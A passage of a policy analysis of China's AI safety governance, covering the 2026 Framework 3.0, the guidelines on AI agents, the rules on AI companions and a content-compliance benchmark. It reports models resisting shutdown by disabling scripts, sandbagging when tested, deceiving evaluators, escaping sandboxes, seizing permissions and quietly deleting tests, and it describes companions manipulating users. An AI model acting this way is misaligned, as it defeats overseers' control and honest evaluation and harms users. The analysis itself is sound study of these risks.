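This is much more practical than the Framework's advice on circuit breakers, at least for incidents that resemble ordinary cybersecurity problems, but it suits loss of control less well. Zhang and colleagues report that TC260 took the ten categories from an existing 2023 national standard, and the examples they give are AI-generated cyberattacks, model tampering and backdoors. If an escaped agent attacked another company, that would presumably count as a cyberattack. But a model that had quietly copied itself and not yet caused any losses might rank low on severity, even though it would be easiest to contain at that stage.

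Zhang and colleagues propose tests for dangerous abilities, which would provide something to measure in the first two phases. They acknowledge that the tests would work less well against dangers nobody had thought to test for. The sudden leap described in version 2.0 could easily produce such a danger.

### Serious concern or a declaration?

Analysts disagree about how much the Framework reveals of the Chinese government's priorities. If TC260 was writing for foreign governments, the passages on human survival could be mostly diplomacy. This view has some support, since TC260 published both versions in English as well as Chinese and listed implementing China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic programme, as a purpose of version 1.0.

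Sheehan and Singer think the main audience was domestic. The CAC presented version 2.0 at a Chinese cybersecurity event, although the United Nations General Assembly the following week would have been a much better place to reach an international audience. At the UN meetings, China instead promoted an initiative on spreading the use of AI. The document also assigns work to Chinese officials and standards bodies, which a purely diplomatic text would not need to do.

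Other official statements suggest that the concern is real. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, President Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. Two months earlier, China's new National Emergency Response Plan had listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes caused by AI. The plan is weaker evidence than Xi's remarks, because "AI security" could just as easily refer to false reports spreading widely as to a model escaping human control. Xi was more explicit in July 2026, when he told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control".

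The sceptical reading relies on what Chinese authorities require. Sheehan and Singer, who take the Framework seriously, accept that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and they don't expect this to change. They also find that the government currently gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks. Zhang and colleagues cite an Asia Society analysis that likewise puts control of information first among the government's concerns. The consultancy Trivium China presented even the emergency guidelines as content control, in a report headlined *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025), although the guidelines also deal with cyberattacks.

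Geopolitechs offers the bureaucratic explanation that the CAC was in no hurry to write more binding law after its rules on generative AI, and that the annual updates of the Framework let it keep its influence through TC260. Geopolitechs nevertheless calls version 1.0 a "declaration" and version 2.0 an "instruction manual". The second label fits the advice on logs and software versions, but it is too generous for the parts on loss of control, which don't explain when to use the circuit breaker.

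The behaviour of Chinese companies also supports the sceptics. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability, but it has not released the findings. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, three Chinese companies promised, along with Western ones, to publish safety frameworks. None of the three has done so, and several of the other signatories haven't either. The new China AI Safety and Development Association brings together leading experts, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* finds that it faces obstacles in turning ambition into influence.

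In early 2026 Chinese officials had to deal with a small, real case of AI acting against its users' wishes. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had spread quickly through technology companies and local governments. CNCERT, which had organised the drafting of version 2.0, warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, citing data security. These measures targeted one product, but in May the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents in general.

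The evidence favours a combination of the two readings. Chinese officials have warned about loss of control too often, and too often to one another, for the warnings to be only a show for foreigners. But in 2024 and 2025 they required no tests for it, while a provider that wanted to launch a chatbot had to satisfy them about thousands of answers on forbidden content. The planned grading standard could narrow that gap if it specifies what developers must do at each of its five levels.

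## The 2026 Framework and the guidelines on AI agents

TC260 published version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. Its list of risks has one entry for false output and another for models that deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or take permissions nobody gave them. Four months earlier, the CAC and two other government bodies had issued guidelines on AI agents, under which users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Neither document is binding, but in November the industry ministry brought some agents under an existing system for approving devices.

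### Separate entries for false output and deceptive behaviour

National Technical Committee 260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) divides risks into inherent, application and derivative risks, as version 2.0 did. The first four inherent risks come from the model itself: hallucination, unreliable safety mechanisms, injection attacks (malicious instructions inserted into a model's input) and unexpected behaviour. The entries on hallucination and unexpected behaviour describe very different problems.

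| | Hallucination | Behaviour that departs from expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The model imitates a complex world from limited data, and its judgments rest on statistics | The model is trying to complete a task or reach a goal |
| What goes wrong | Output doesn't match reality, is invented or departs from the context the model was given | The model breaks rules, takes permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and gets around safeguards |
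| Worst cases named | None | It deceives evaluators, hides its real abilities or refuses users' instructions |

The museum chatbot's wrong closing time is a hallucination. A wrong answer is also a hallucination when the chatbot has been given the correct hours, because its output departs from the context. TC260 concedes that statistical judgments cannot be absolutely reliable. For the same reason, the Interim Measures and the Hangzhou court had required only an effort to be accurate.

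A model can do everything in the right-hand column without making a false statement. The coding agent that quietly deleted a test did not clearly fit any entry in version 1.0, but it fits this one because it broke the rules to complete a task. The Chinese sentence ends with 等 ("and so on"), so its examples are not a complete list. The entry can therefore cover the agent even though TC260 mentions deceiving "evaluators" and the agent's engineers were supervising ordinary work.

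Developers should therefore test for the two problems separately. Better data and software that looks up documents may reduce wrong answers, but neither stops a model from hiding what it can do. A model that scores highly on factual accuracy could still do badly on purpose in a test of its hacking ability, and a chatbot that constantly gets opening hours wrong may have no tendency to deceive anyone.

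TC260 doesn't explain why it separated the entries, and it doesn't define deception. The second entry's heading compares behaviour with what people expected, so an assessor could apply it without deciding whether a model has intentions. But TC260 is inconsistent about this, because it also writes that models "actively" deceive evaluators and, in a later entry, refers to agents forming an "intention" to attack.

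The savings app fits neither entry well. Its reply was true, and it misled customers, whom the entry on unexpected behaviour does not mention as victims of deception. TC260 seems to worry about deception here mainly because it weakens human control over AI, which is a different concern from protecting customers from misleading answers.

An entry among the data risks comes closer to covering omissions. It concerns personal information that a model states incorrectly or incompletely, harming the person it describes. The entry would cover Baidu's false claim that a Nanjing lawyer had been sentenced to prison, as well as an answer that mentioned a person's arrest but left out the acquittal. It doesn't cover the case of the app's customer, because the fund's frozen withdrawals are not personal information.

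### Models that resist shutdown or notice a test

Under the entry on unexpected behaviour, TC260 added a box on "unintended autonomous behaviour" that describes three kinds of incident. Some models refused an instruction to shut down and altered or disabled the script that would have stopped them. Others noticed that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Models also exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, escaped from it and broke into real systems.

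The box attributes the cases to industry reports and does not name a model or company. The last kind of case closely resembles the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, two months before publication. The drafters write of "individual" models and give no rates, so the box does not show how common such behaviour is. They conclude that the behaviour could defeat safety constraints, let models evade human intervention and make safety evaluations less reliable.

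Unreliable evaluations would be a particular problem in China, where filing depends heavily on tests. A model that detected that it was being tested could answer more carefully during the test than afterwards, and the national standard for generative AI services has no check for this. A provider can already undermine the tests by training its model on the questions, but even an honest provider might not know that its model behaves differently when tested.

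Some people involved in the new version want more varied testing. Li Yangchun works at the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the drafting bodies. In 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster, Li described tests whose content and scenarios change as the technology develops. Companies would assess themselves, outside bodies would verify the results, and regulators would make spot checks.

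Changing the questions would make it harder to prepare a model for them, but a model might still notice that it was being tested, so evaluators would also need tests that look like ordinary use. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, acknowledged that regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards still had to be developed.

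### Agents and autonomous cyberattacks

Version 3.0 has a separate group of risks for agents. *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026), a commentary on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), gives an example that helps explain them. A user asks an agent to book a flight to Shanghai for no more than 5,000 yuan. The agent has to read a calendar, confirm the user's identity, compare prices, enter a booking system and pay.

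TC260 lists four places where such a task can go wrong:

- **Identity and permissions.** A thief steals the agent's login details, or the agent has access to far more than it needs.
- **Planning.** The agent misunderstands the request, drifts from it or falls under the influence of someone who replaces its goal.
- **Tools.** An attacker tampers with the booking service, which then feeds the agent false data.
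- **Memory.** The agent stores something false or private, and this distorts a later decision or leaks.

A duty to generate accurate content wouldn't address most of these risks. If the agent buys a ticket to the wrong city, the user has spent money on the wrong ticket even if the confirmation email is accurate. TC260 covers robots and other "embodied" AI in a separate group of risks, and warns that a hallucination in these systems can lead to physical injury. The error is then a physical movement, which a rule on the accuracy of generated content is poorly suited to prevent.

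The entries on cyberattacks separate misuse from loss of control. In the entry on misuse, an attacker with little skill types an instruction in ordinary language and the AI carries out a complex attack. Another entry covers the risk that defences based on fixed rules and known samples of malicious code will fail against attacks that adapt automatically.

The entry on autonomous attacks covers a different case, in which an agent with a legitimate task oversteps the rules, decides by itself to attack another system and completes the attack. TC260 says this could, in serious cases, cause large-scale incidents with no advance warning. A second box explains how a fault in reasoning becomes a real attack. In a chatbot, the fault would produce a bad answer, but an agent can act on it if developers give it access to networks, programs and files without constraining, isolating or monitoring it well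 enough.

National rivalry probably explains some of the attention to cyberattacks. The day before TC260 published version 3.0, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, as The Straits Times reported. But the entry on autonomous attacks also covers Chinese models, and one of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had got around a British test sandbox in August.

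### The warning about self-accelerating development

In the preface, TC260 warns that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models learn and optimise by themselves and improve recursively, with each better system helping to produce the next. TC260 calls for vigilance about whether AI's speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control.

The Chinese wording, 已显现出, means that the trend "has already appeared". The summary printed with Thorbecke's column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) has the milder "may show". The difference matters because version 2.0 placed its sudden leap in intelligence in the future. Developers could try to measure a trend that has already begun, for example by recording how much of their research AI does. But the preface gives no measure and no point at which anyone should slow down.

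Thorbecke wants the United States and China to slow the race and open direct channels for companies and researchers to share safety information. TC260 also wants international cooperation, but it names the World AI Cooperation Organization as a platform for it and does not propose a slowdown. Its general principles call for research into common rules on "catastrophic" AI risks, but the same paragraph makes innovation the first priority.

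Local governments, however, have economic reasons to encourage self-improving AI. In October, Beijing published ten measures to promote agents. Lin Jianhua, deputy head of the city's development and reform commission, said it would support designs and training methods that let models learn while in use and evolve by themselves, according to Science and Technology Daily's *十条举措让智能体更“能干”* (2026). A model that learns from its users need not design its successor, so this may not be the recursive improvement TC260 has in mind. Still, a company in Beijing might reasonably conclude that officials want more self-improvement and that some vigilance can be added later.

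### A yardstick for regulators

The official release notice, 网信中国's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names TC260 as the publisher, as it was for the earlier versions. An editor's note in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributes the Framework to "the Chinese government", which overstates the document's authority.

In the article below that note, Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, explains more precisely that the Framework is not mandatory but can serve as a benchmark. In the Chinese interview from which the article comes, 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen compares it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company. A company that ignored it would break no law but might face difficult questions from the CAC. Wen also expects users to place more trust in companies that follow it.

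央视新闻 reports that version 3.0 puts more emphasis on matching safety measures to grades of risk. This responds to the main complaint about the five grades in version 2.0, that they led to no particular action. Under version 3.0, companies should build safety requirements into design, development, launch, operation and withdrawal from service. 虎嗅网 describes similar coverage for agents, from design through planning, tool use and memory to decommissioning. A regulator could use such a list to ask better questions during an inspection, but would need a binding rule to fine a company for a poor answer.

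### What the agent guidelines contain

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Agents*. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates them in full. The Opinions define agents as intelligent systems "capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". Execution separates an agent from a chatbot that only produces replies. The definition would cover the coding agent but probably not the savings app, unless the app could move the customer's money.

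Much of the document promotes the industry, and it lists 19 fields of use, from farming to courts. The safety provisions include three ideas about human control.

Under the guidelines, developers and officials should distinguish between decisions that only the user may take, decisions that need the user's authorisation and decisions an agent may take alone. An AI agent that books travel might compare prices by itself, ask before paying and let the user decide whether to accept a non-refundable ticket. The guidelines don't assign specific decisions to these categories. Geopolitechs lists some that will need to be assigned, such as deleting files, approving a loan or emailing a customer.

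Users also keep the right to know what an agent does autonomously and to make the final decision about it. The Straits Times mentions only the final decision, but the right to know is at least as important. It would cover the coding agent's deletion of a test, because the engineers could not overrule the deletion without knowing about it. The right to know is the closest the Chinese documents have come so far to a rule against deceptive conduct by an AI system, although the three agencies do not specify what an agent must disclose or when.

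The guidelines call for tools that can discover, intervene in, block and recover from "non-compliant" behaviour. For example, monitoring software could detect the coding agent's attempt to delete a test and pause the work for an engineer to review. A permission system could block the deletion, and a backup could restore the file if it had already been deleted. This is more concrete than the circuit breaker in version 2.0 of the Framework, because it covers small failures as well as "extreme situations". But the software needs criteria for what counts as non-compliant, and deleting a test is sometimes a good repair.

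**Limits outside the model.** Another provision calls for "behavioural guardrails" and for ways to trace an agent's actions. 虎嗅网 describes how a control layer of this kind can work. Before each use of a tool, separate software checks the agent's identity and permissions and the risk of the action, then allows the action, blocks it or asks a person. An agent that passes part of the job to another agent can't give it wider permissions than its own. These checks are a stricter safeguard than the model's training and back it up if it fails.

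That design supports a view Geopolitechs attributes to many Chinese experts. They think catastrophic stories about agents are overstated, because people can always cap an agent's computing power, spending and access, or switch it off. American experts worry more that agents will find ways around such caps. The boxes in version 3.0 give the American worry some support, since they describe models disabling shutdown scripts and escaping isolation. Caps are still useful only if the agent can't change them, and developers have to test that too.

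Other provisions list data poisoning, system vulnerabilities and loss of operational control as security risks, and aim to prevent people from using agents for attacks, fraud or spreading false information. The guidelines also propose voluntary credit ratings for companies, with consequences for false advertising, luring people into purchases and hiding information about defects. These are all kinds of misconduct, and a company can hide a defect without stating anything false. A customer of the savings app might find such a rating useful, but it would not entitle them to compensation.

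### Why the guidelines do not bind

Several features of the official text show that the guidelines are policy and not a binding rule:

- Their Chinese title calls them 实施意见, "implementation opinions", whereas the Interim Measures are a departmental rule.
- They have no commencement date and no penalties.
- They call for faster research into policies and regulations on agents, which would be unnecessary if the guidelines were those regulations.
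- Their last part leaves the three agencies to refine "supporting policies". A CAC official repeated this in answers to the press.

Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), published on the Chinese government's website, calls the guidelines on AI agents "implementation guidelines". Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes them as high-level opinions that prepare for regulation. Nothing in the guidelines' text supports a vendor's claim that they became enforceable in July 2026.

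English reports can still give the wrong impression. A Reuters report in The Straits Times calls the document guidelines but says they "require developers" to get better at discovering and blocking improper behaviour. In the bilingual text published by the newsletter Sinocism, that sentence has no subject. It appears in a passage on improving the tools for building agents and reads as a goal for the whole industry. Elsewhere in the translation, "shall" often refers to what the agencies are to do next.

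The guidelines may nevertheless affect what companies do. A state-owned bank that wants approval for an agent, for example, would have good reason to take them into account. In *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a summary of Chinese commentary, the lawyer Wang Xinrui describes them as a supporting document for the State Council's "AI+" plan, which aims for over 70% of the market to use agents and similar products by 2027. Wang thinks they give governments, state-owned companies and large platforms rules for trials and rollout, and expects legislation to settle the common legal questions later.

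The guidelines also prepare for stricter treatment of some agents. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the relevant regulators are to decide where companies may use agents and to introduce filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, companies would mostly assess themselves. Because an agent's treatment depends on where people use it and what harm it could do there, regulators might again overlook a very capable agent inside a laboratory.

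### Human control as official policy, and the first firmer step

President Xi Jinping called in Shanghai in July 2026 for AI to remain under human control. He also said that the authorities should watch both the intrinsic and the derivative risks of AI, according to The Straits Times. Both are also categories in the Framework, and version 3.0 lists keeping AI always under human control among its principles. The speech creates no legal duty, but Xi's personal backing makes it much harder for a ministry to dismiss loss of control as a foreign preoccupation.

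In August, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. Meanwhile, rules on agents are being introduced piecemeal. Science and Technology Daily's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026) reports that in November twenty organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched a voluntary pact on trust and connections between agents. The May guidelines encourage this kind of self-regulation.

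The industry ministry went further the same month, issuing a notice that brings agents preinstalled on phones and other devices under network-access management, the ministry's system for approving telecommunications equipment. People's Daily Online's *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (2026) describes the change in its headline as agents needing a licence before they start work.

The same article cites a warning from the China Academy of Industrial Internet about "unauthorised autonomous action". To finish its task, an agent finds and uses login details with higher permissions without asking the user. This leaves no approval record and may trigger a deletion or another dangerous operation. Checking a device before sale could reveal whether its agent has more access than it needs. But the notice is about preinstalled agents, so it offers little protection against agents that users download later or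 that developers run on their own servers.

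## The 2026 measures on human-like AI and emotional manipulation

Since 15 July 2026, companies that offer AI companions in China may not use emotional manipulation to lead users into harmful decisions, or make users dependent in ways that damage their real relationships. A company can break these bans even if its chatbot never makes a false statement. The bans are China's closest binding counterpart to the European Union's ban on manipulative AI techniques. But they cover only services that offer lasting emotional interaction, and the final text dropped the draft's bans on false promises and misleading information.

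The bans are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026), called the Human-Like AI Measures below to distinguish them from the Interim Measures of 2023. The CAC published a draft for comment on 27 December 2025 and issued the final version on 10 April 2026 with four other bodies, including the police ministry and the market regulator.

### Which services the measures cover

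The measures apply to services that offer the public in mainland China "sustained emotional interaction", such as care, companionship or support, by simulating a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication. The draft did not include the word "sustained". The final text also excludes customer service, factual questions and answers, office assistants, education and research, if they don't involve such interaction.

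*AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Han Kun Law Offices, 2026) treats continuity as the deciding factor, so the rules cover long-term companionship but not a single chat with a customer service bot. This partly answers the Carnegie Endowment's (2026) question about whether the draft covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. It remains unclear whether the rules apply when someone confides in a general chatbot every night, because the text sets no minimum number of conversations or days. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong and Wang, 2026) also finds that the definitions need work and proposes a general definition followed by a list of examples.

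The measures cover neither the savings app nor the coding agent. They might cover the app if it kept up the persona of a caring friend for months.

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says the measures probably don't cover providers based abroad, whereas the 2023 Interim Measures expressly do. The draft also excluded products aimed at users overseas, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, and the final text still applies only to services for the public in China. A Chinese company could therefore sell a more manipulative companion abroad without breaking these rules.

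### From the draft to the final text

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| False promises | Banned if they "seriously affect" users' behaviour (Art. 7(4)) | No such clause |
| Dependence | Ban on services that damage social relationships (Art. 7(4)) | Ban on excessive catering to users that induces dependence or addiction and damages real relationships (Art. 8(5)) |
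| Emotional manipulation | Banned if it harms dignity or mental health (Art. 7(5)) | Banned if it induces unreasonable decisions that harm the user's lawful rights and interests (Art. 8(6)) |
| Unreasonable decisions | Ban on inducing them by algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps" (Art. 7(6)) | Covered by the ban on emotional manipulation "and other means" (Art. 8(6)) |
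| The company's aims | Replacing social contact, controlling users' minds or inducing dependence may not be "design goals" (Art. 9) | The same aims may not be "service goals" (Art. 10) |
| Leaving the service | Companionship services may not stop users from leaving (Art. 18) | No covered service may obstruct an exit, for instance by continuing the conversation (Art. 19) |
| Who must obey the bans | Providers and users (Art. 7) | Providers (Art. 8) |
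| Fines | None (Art. 29) | Up to 200,000 yuan (Art. 30) |

The dropped clause on false promises would have required an official to show that the promise was untrue and that it seriously influenced the user. An AI companion that persuaded someone to keep paying by promising a refund it could not give would have been an obvious case. Without the clause, officials have to treat such a promise as a form of manipulation.

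On the natural reading of the text, the ban on **induced dependence** applies only when excessive catering to a user causes both emotional dependence and damage to the user's real relationships. News reports have shortened this. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026), for example, describes a ban on services "that lead to emotional dependence". Requiring damage to relationships creates an odd gap, since a very lonely user may have few left to damage.

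The ban on **emotional manipulation** likewise requires both a technique and effects. The company must have induced the user to make an unreasonable decision that harmed their rights or interests. Han Kun give improper pressure to spend or invest as examples, and stress that the ban targets manipulation through simulated feeling. An affectionate or human-like chatbot is legal in itself. The measures don't define "manipulation" or "unreasonable", so officials have to distinguish warm replies from manipulative ones.

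Dropping "misleading information" matters more for the comparison with Western rules. A companion might recommend the savings app's fund and, like the app, leave out the frozen withdrawals. The draft clause fitted that omission well. Under the final text, an official could still argue that a misleading half-truth is one of the "other means", but the company could object more easily.

Neither ban mentions intent or knowledge, and neither is limited to requiring "effective measures", as the accuracy duty in the 2023 Interim Measures is. Read literally, they make a provider responsible even if its model learned manipulative habits that no engineer wanted, though a company could argue that the word "induce" implies intent.

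Article 10 does depend on purpose. A provider breaks it by making dependence or psychological control a goal of the service, even before anyone is harmed. Proving that goal would probably take internal documents or evidence of how engineers trained the model. A company that rewarded its model for long conversations would almost certainly argue that its goal was customer satisfaction.

Only providers are liable under all these provisions. The draft's bans also covered users, such as someone who builds a manipulative character for others to talk to, but users are now liable only under other laws. Dong and Wang criticise the measures for leaving the position of the regulated parties unclear and want separate duties for direct and indirect providers.

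The penalties largely follow the 2023 rules, but regulators who order a service to stop can now add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about US$1,500 to US$15,000). The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan when a breach endangers life or health and has harmful consequences.

### Warnings, crises and children

Providers must tell users that they are dealing with an AI and not a person, in addition to following the general labelling rules. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, providers must repeat this in a pop-up or similar notice. They must also give a separate reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use. Article 18 applies the two-hour reminder to all users, although Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) limits it to those who seem addicted.

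Han Kun expects that people who know they are talking to a machine will be much less likely to become dependent. That seems optimistic. In *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (Fu, 2026), a 24-year-old woman, Li Linlin, describes losing an AI boyfriend who she presumably knew was a machine and with whom she had exchanged about 700,000 words over two years.

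The draft required a human to take over the conversation when a user explicitly threatened suicide or self-harm. The final text dropped this requirement, so a provider may have a member of staff take over or leave the conversation to the model. When a user shows extreme emotion, the service must respond with calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If the user's life is clearly in danger or the user is suffering a major financial loss, the provider must intervene with suitable assistance and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. Including financial loss could help victims of scams.

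To meet these duties, a provider has to watch for distress and dependence. A company could use the same information to tell when a user is easiest to persuade. The measures require providers to protect privacy and to get separate consent before training a model on sensitive personal information from conversations. They do not specifically ban using signs of distress to time a sales offer, so regulators would have to rely on the manipulation clause.

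The final measures protect minors more strongly than the draft, which allowed emotional companionship for minors with a guardian's consent. Providers may no longer offer virtual partners or relatives to any minor, and they need a guardian's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14. They must also identify minors and move them to a special mode that has time limits and lets guardians block characters and restrict spending.

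Protections for older people, by contrast, became weaker. The draft banned services that imitate an elderly user's relatives, but the final text provides only for guidance, clear warnings and prompt help. A service may therefore imitate an elderly user's daughter, subject to the general bans. The measures currently give no special status to a severely depressed adult of thirty. Dong and Wang object that the measures' test of who is vulnerable is too simple, and would add a person's mental condition.

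Providers must assess their service before launch, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The subjects they must assess include training data, crisis handling, hours of use and complaints, but the list doesn't name manipulation. An assessor could test for manipulation fairly simply, by having simulated users say they are leaving and counting how often the companion pleads with them to stay.

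### A companion that says it will suffer

Suppose a user tells her AI companion that she plans to cancel her subscription. The companion replies that it will suffer if she leaves. She feels guilty and pays for another year, which she can't afford.

The accuracy duty in the 2023 Interim Measures is poorly suited to this case. The companion's only claim is about itself, so it can't be checked against a timetable or news report, and people disagree about whether an AI could suffer and what would count as evidence. An official could treat the claim as untrue and ask the provider to stop its model from professing feelings. But the companion could then say, "If you leave, all our conversations will be gone," which may be accurate and puts just as much pressure on her.

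The manipulation clause fits much better, because the official can consider how the companion obtained the renewal and what it cost her, without having to decide whether the companion can suffer. The official would still need to show that renewing was unreasonable, which is easier if she is in debt than if she can afford the app and enjoys it. If the plea only kept her up for another hour, it would be hard to prove harm to her lawful interests.

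Other provisions apply to variations of the case:

- If she presses the exit button and the companion keeps pleading, the provider breaches Article 19, and nobody has to prove harm. It is less clear whether "I should go to bed" counts as a request to exit.
- If the companion pleads every time she plans to see friends, and she gradually stops seeing them, the dependence clause applies. A single plea would hardly be enough.
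- If the company trained the model to prevent cancellations by making people dependent, it has a forbidden goal under Article 10, whether or not this user gave in.
- If she is fifteen and the companion plays her boyfriend, the service is illegal whatever it tells her.

Latham & Watkins advises providers to check training data, filter output and moderate content. Filters work best on sentences that are objectionable on their own. "I'll miss you" is harmless when a chatbot says it once but may be manipulative when it is repeated fifty times, so a provider would also have to examine whole conversations and what users did afterwards.

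### The shutdowns of July 2026

Several large companies closed their companion features instead of adapting them. Tencent removed the companion feature from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that ByteDance gave notice on 3 July that the "agents" in Doubao would go offline on 15 July, citing "product function adjustments". Alibaba announced the next day that Qwen would disable human-like and user-made agents on 10 July and the rest on 15 July. *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (China Economic Review, 2026) explains that these agents were chatbots with a fixed persona, not the kind that book flights or repair software.

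Some headlines overstated the government's role. Fortune ran Associated Press' *'I still miss him'* (2026) under a headline saying Beijing had deleted people's AI boyfriends overnight. The measures do not ban AI companions for adults, and ByteDance directed Doubao's users to its separate companion app, Maoxiang. According to Sixth Tone, operators of rival apps reported an influx of users and began asking for identity documents. The rules may have pushed companions from general chatbots into dedicated products, where a company can more easily check ages and limit its legal exposure.

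Compliance was probably not the companies' only motive. An industry observer quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) suggested that they also wanted to spend less on products with limited commercial prospects. The authorities were already putting pressure on the sector. In June, Shanghai's internet regulator had announced the removal of more than 14,000 non-compliant agents.

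Supporters of the measures mostly stress the risk of isolation. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, in which over 20% said they wanted to talk only to AI. The survey figure doesn't show whether chatbots caused the withdrawal or attracted children who were already withdrawn. Chen Liang, a law dean in Chongqing, told Xinhua that the rules would move companies away from maximising engagement. The exit rule and the ban on making dependence a goal give them a reason to change.

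Some companies have warned that rigid rules would hold back innovation (ChinaTechNews.com, *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*, 2026). Many users objected for more personal reasons. One of them, Li, told Fu that it was as if parents had forced the couple apart. *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that others suspected the government wanted to raise the birth rate, though the measures themselves refer to safety, health and users' rights.

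The users' grief supports the regulators' view that people become deeply attached to these services. It also exposes a weakness in the measures, which place no specific duty on providers to help dependent users when a service closes. A provider has to give advance notice or, if it can't, publish an announcement. Users also have a right to copy their chat histories, but Qwen closed its human-like agents five days before that right took effect.

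## What tests of Chinese models show about accuracy, censorship and deception

Language models built in China do well in tests of China's content rules, though the best American models do about as well. The Chinese models refuse more questions about Chinese politics than American models do, and some of their answers are evasive or false. When working as agents, both Chinese and American models often hide failures or misstate what they can do. The studies don't show that the content rules cause or prevent this deceptive behaviour.

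### A benchmark based on the content rules

In *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, nine Chinese and eleven foreign, on 2,303 questions in Chinese. They took 2,100 questions from an existing set by Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute and wrote the other 203. Those 203 are about China's constitution, with 90 on facts, 90 on legal provisions and 23 on applying it to a situation.

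Three "judge agents", language models from Alibaba, OpenAI and Google, separately classified each answer by whether it complied with the rules and whether it was a refusal, and the majority verdict counted. At least two legal experts used TC260's technical document of February 2024 to correct a sample of the verdicts on which the judges disagreed. A DeepSeek model then turned the corrections into notes for the judges on general criteria, past cases and borderline cases.

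To check the method, three legal experts labelled a separate sample of 249 answers. The judges agreed with the experts' majority 98.8% of the time, but a judge that approved everything would have been right 91% of the time, because the published figures imply that only 22 of the answers broke the rules. The number of violations caught is more informative. The three judges together caught 21 of the 22, while a single judge without the experts' corrections caught 13. The experts often disagreed with each other. Their agreement score was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

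The researchers give exact compliance rates for ten of the models:

| Chinese model | Compliance | Foreign model | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 98.0% | Claude 4.5 | 98.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 96.8% | GPT-5.1 | 95.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.6% | Gemma 2 27B | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 86.4% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.2% |
| Yi-34B | 73.2% | Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% |

An American model, which Chinese regulators had not shaped, scored highest in the table. Two of the Chinese models scored below the national standard's 90% pass mark, though one is small and the other dates from before 2024.

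On average, the Chinese models did better in all six categories of question. The gap was widest on the constitution and "socialist core values", and narrower on commercial violations. The paper shows these averages only in a chart, without the numbers, so it is hard to tell exactly how large the gaps are. The pattern still suggests that Chinese developers put their extra effort mainly into political content.

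A model can also score well by refusing to answer, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge. In a further test, they told models to play a dangerous character, then added an instruction not to refuse. When the models were told only to play the character, the Chinese models' average compliance rose from 97.0% to 98.8%, while the foreign models' fell from 88.6% to 75.4%. But the Chinese models stayed within the rules by refusing almost everything, as their refusal rate rose from 80.3% to 98.0%. When the models were also told not to refuse, compliance fell to 90.6% for the Chinese models and 61.4% for the foreign ones.

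The researchers note that their results cover only Chinese text and the versions they tested, and they call for tests of more models and more checking by experts. A bigger problem for judging accuracy is that they merged factual violations with violations of opinion when they validated the judges, so a score of 98% doesn't show how often a model gets its facts right.

### Refusal, omission and false statements about politics

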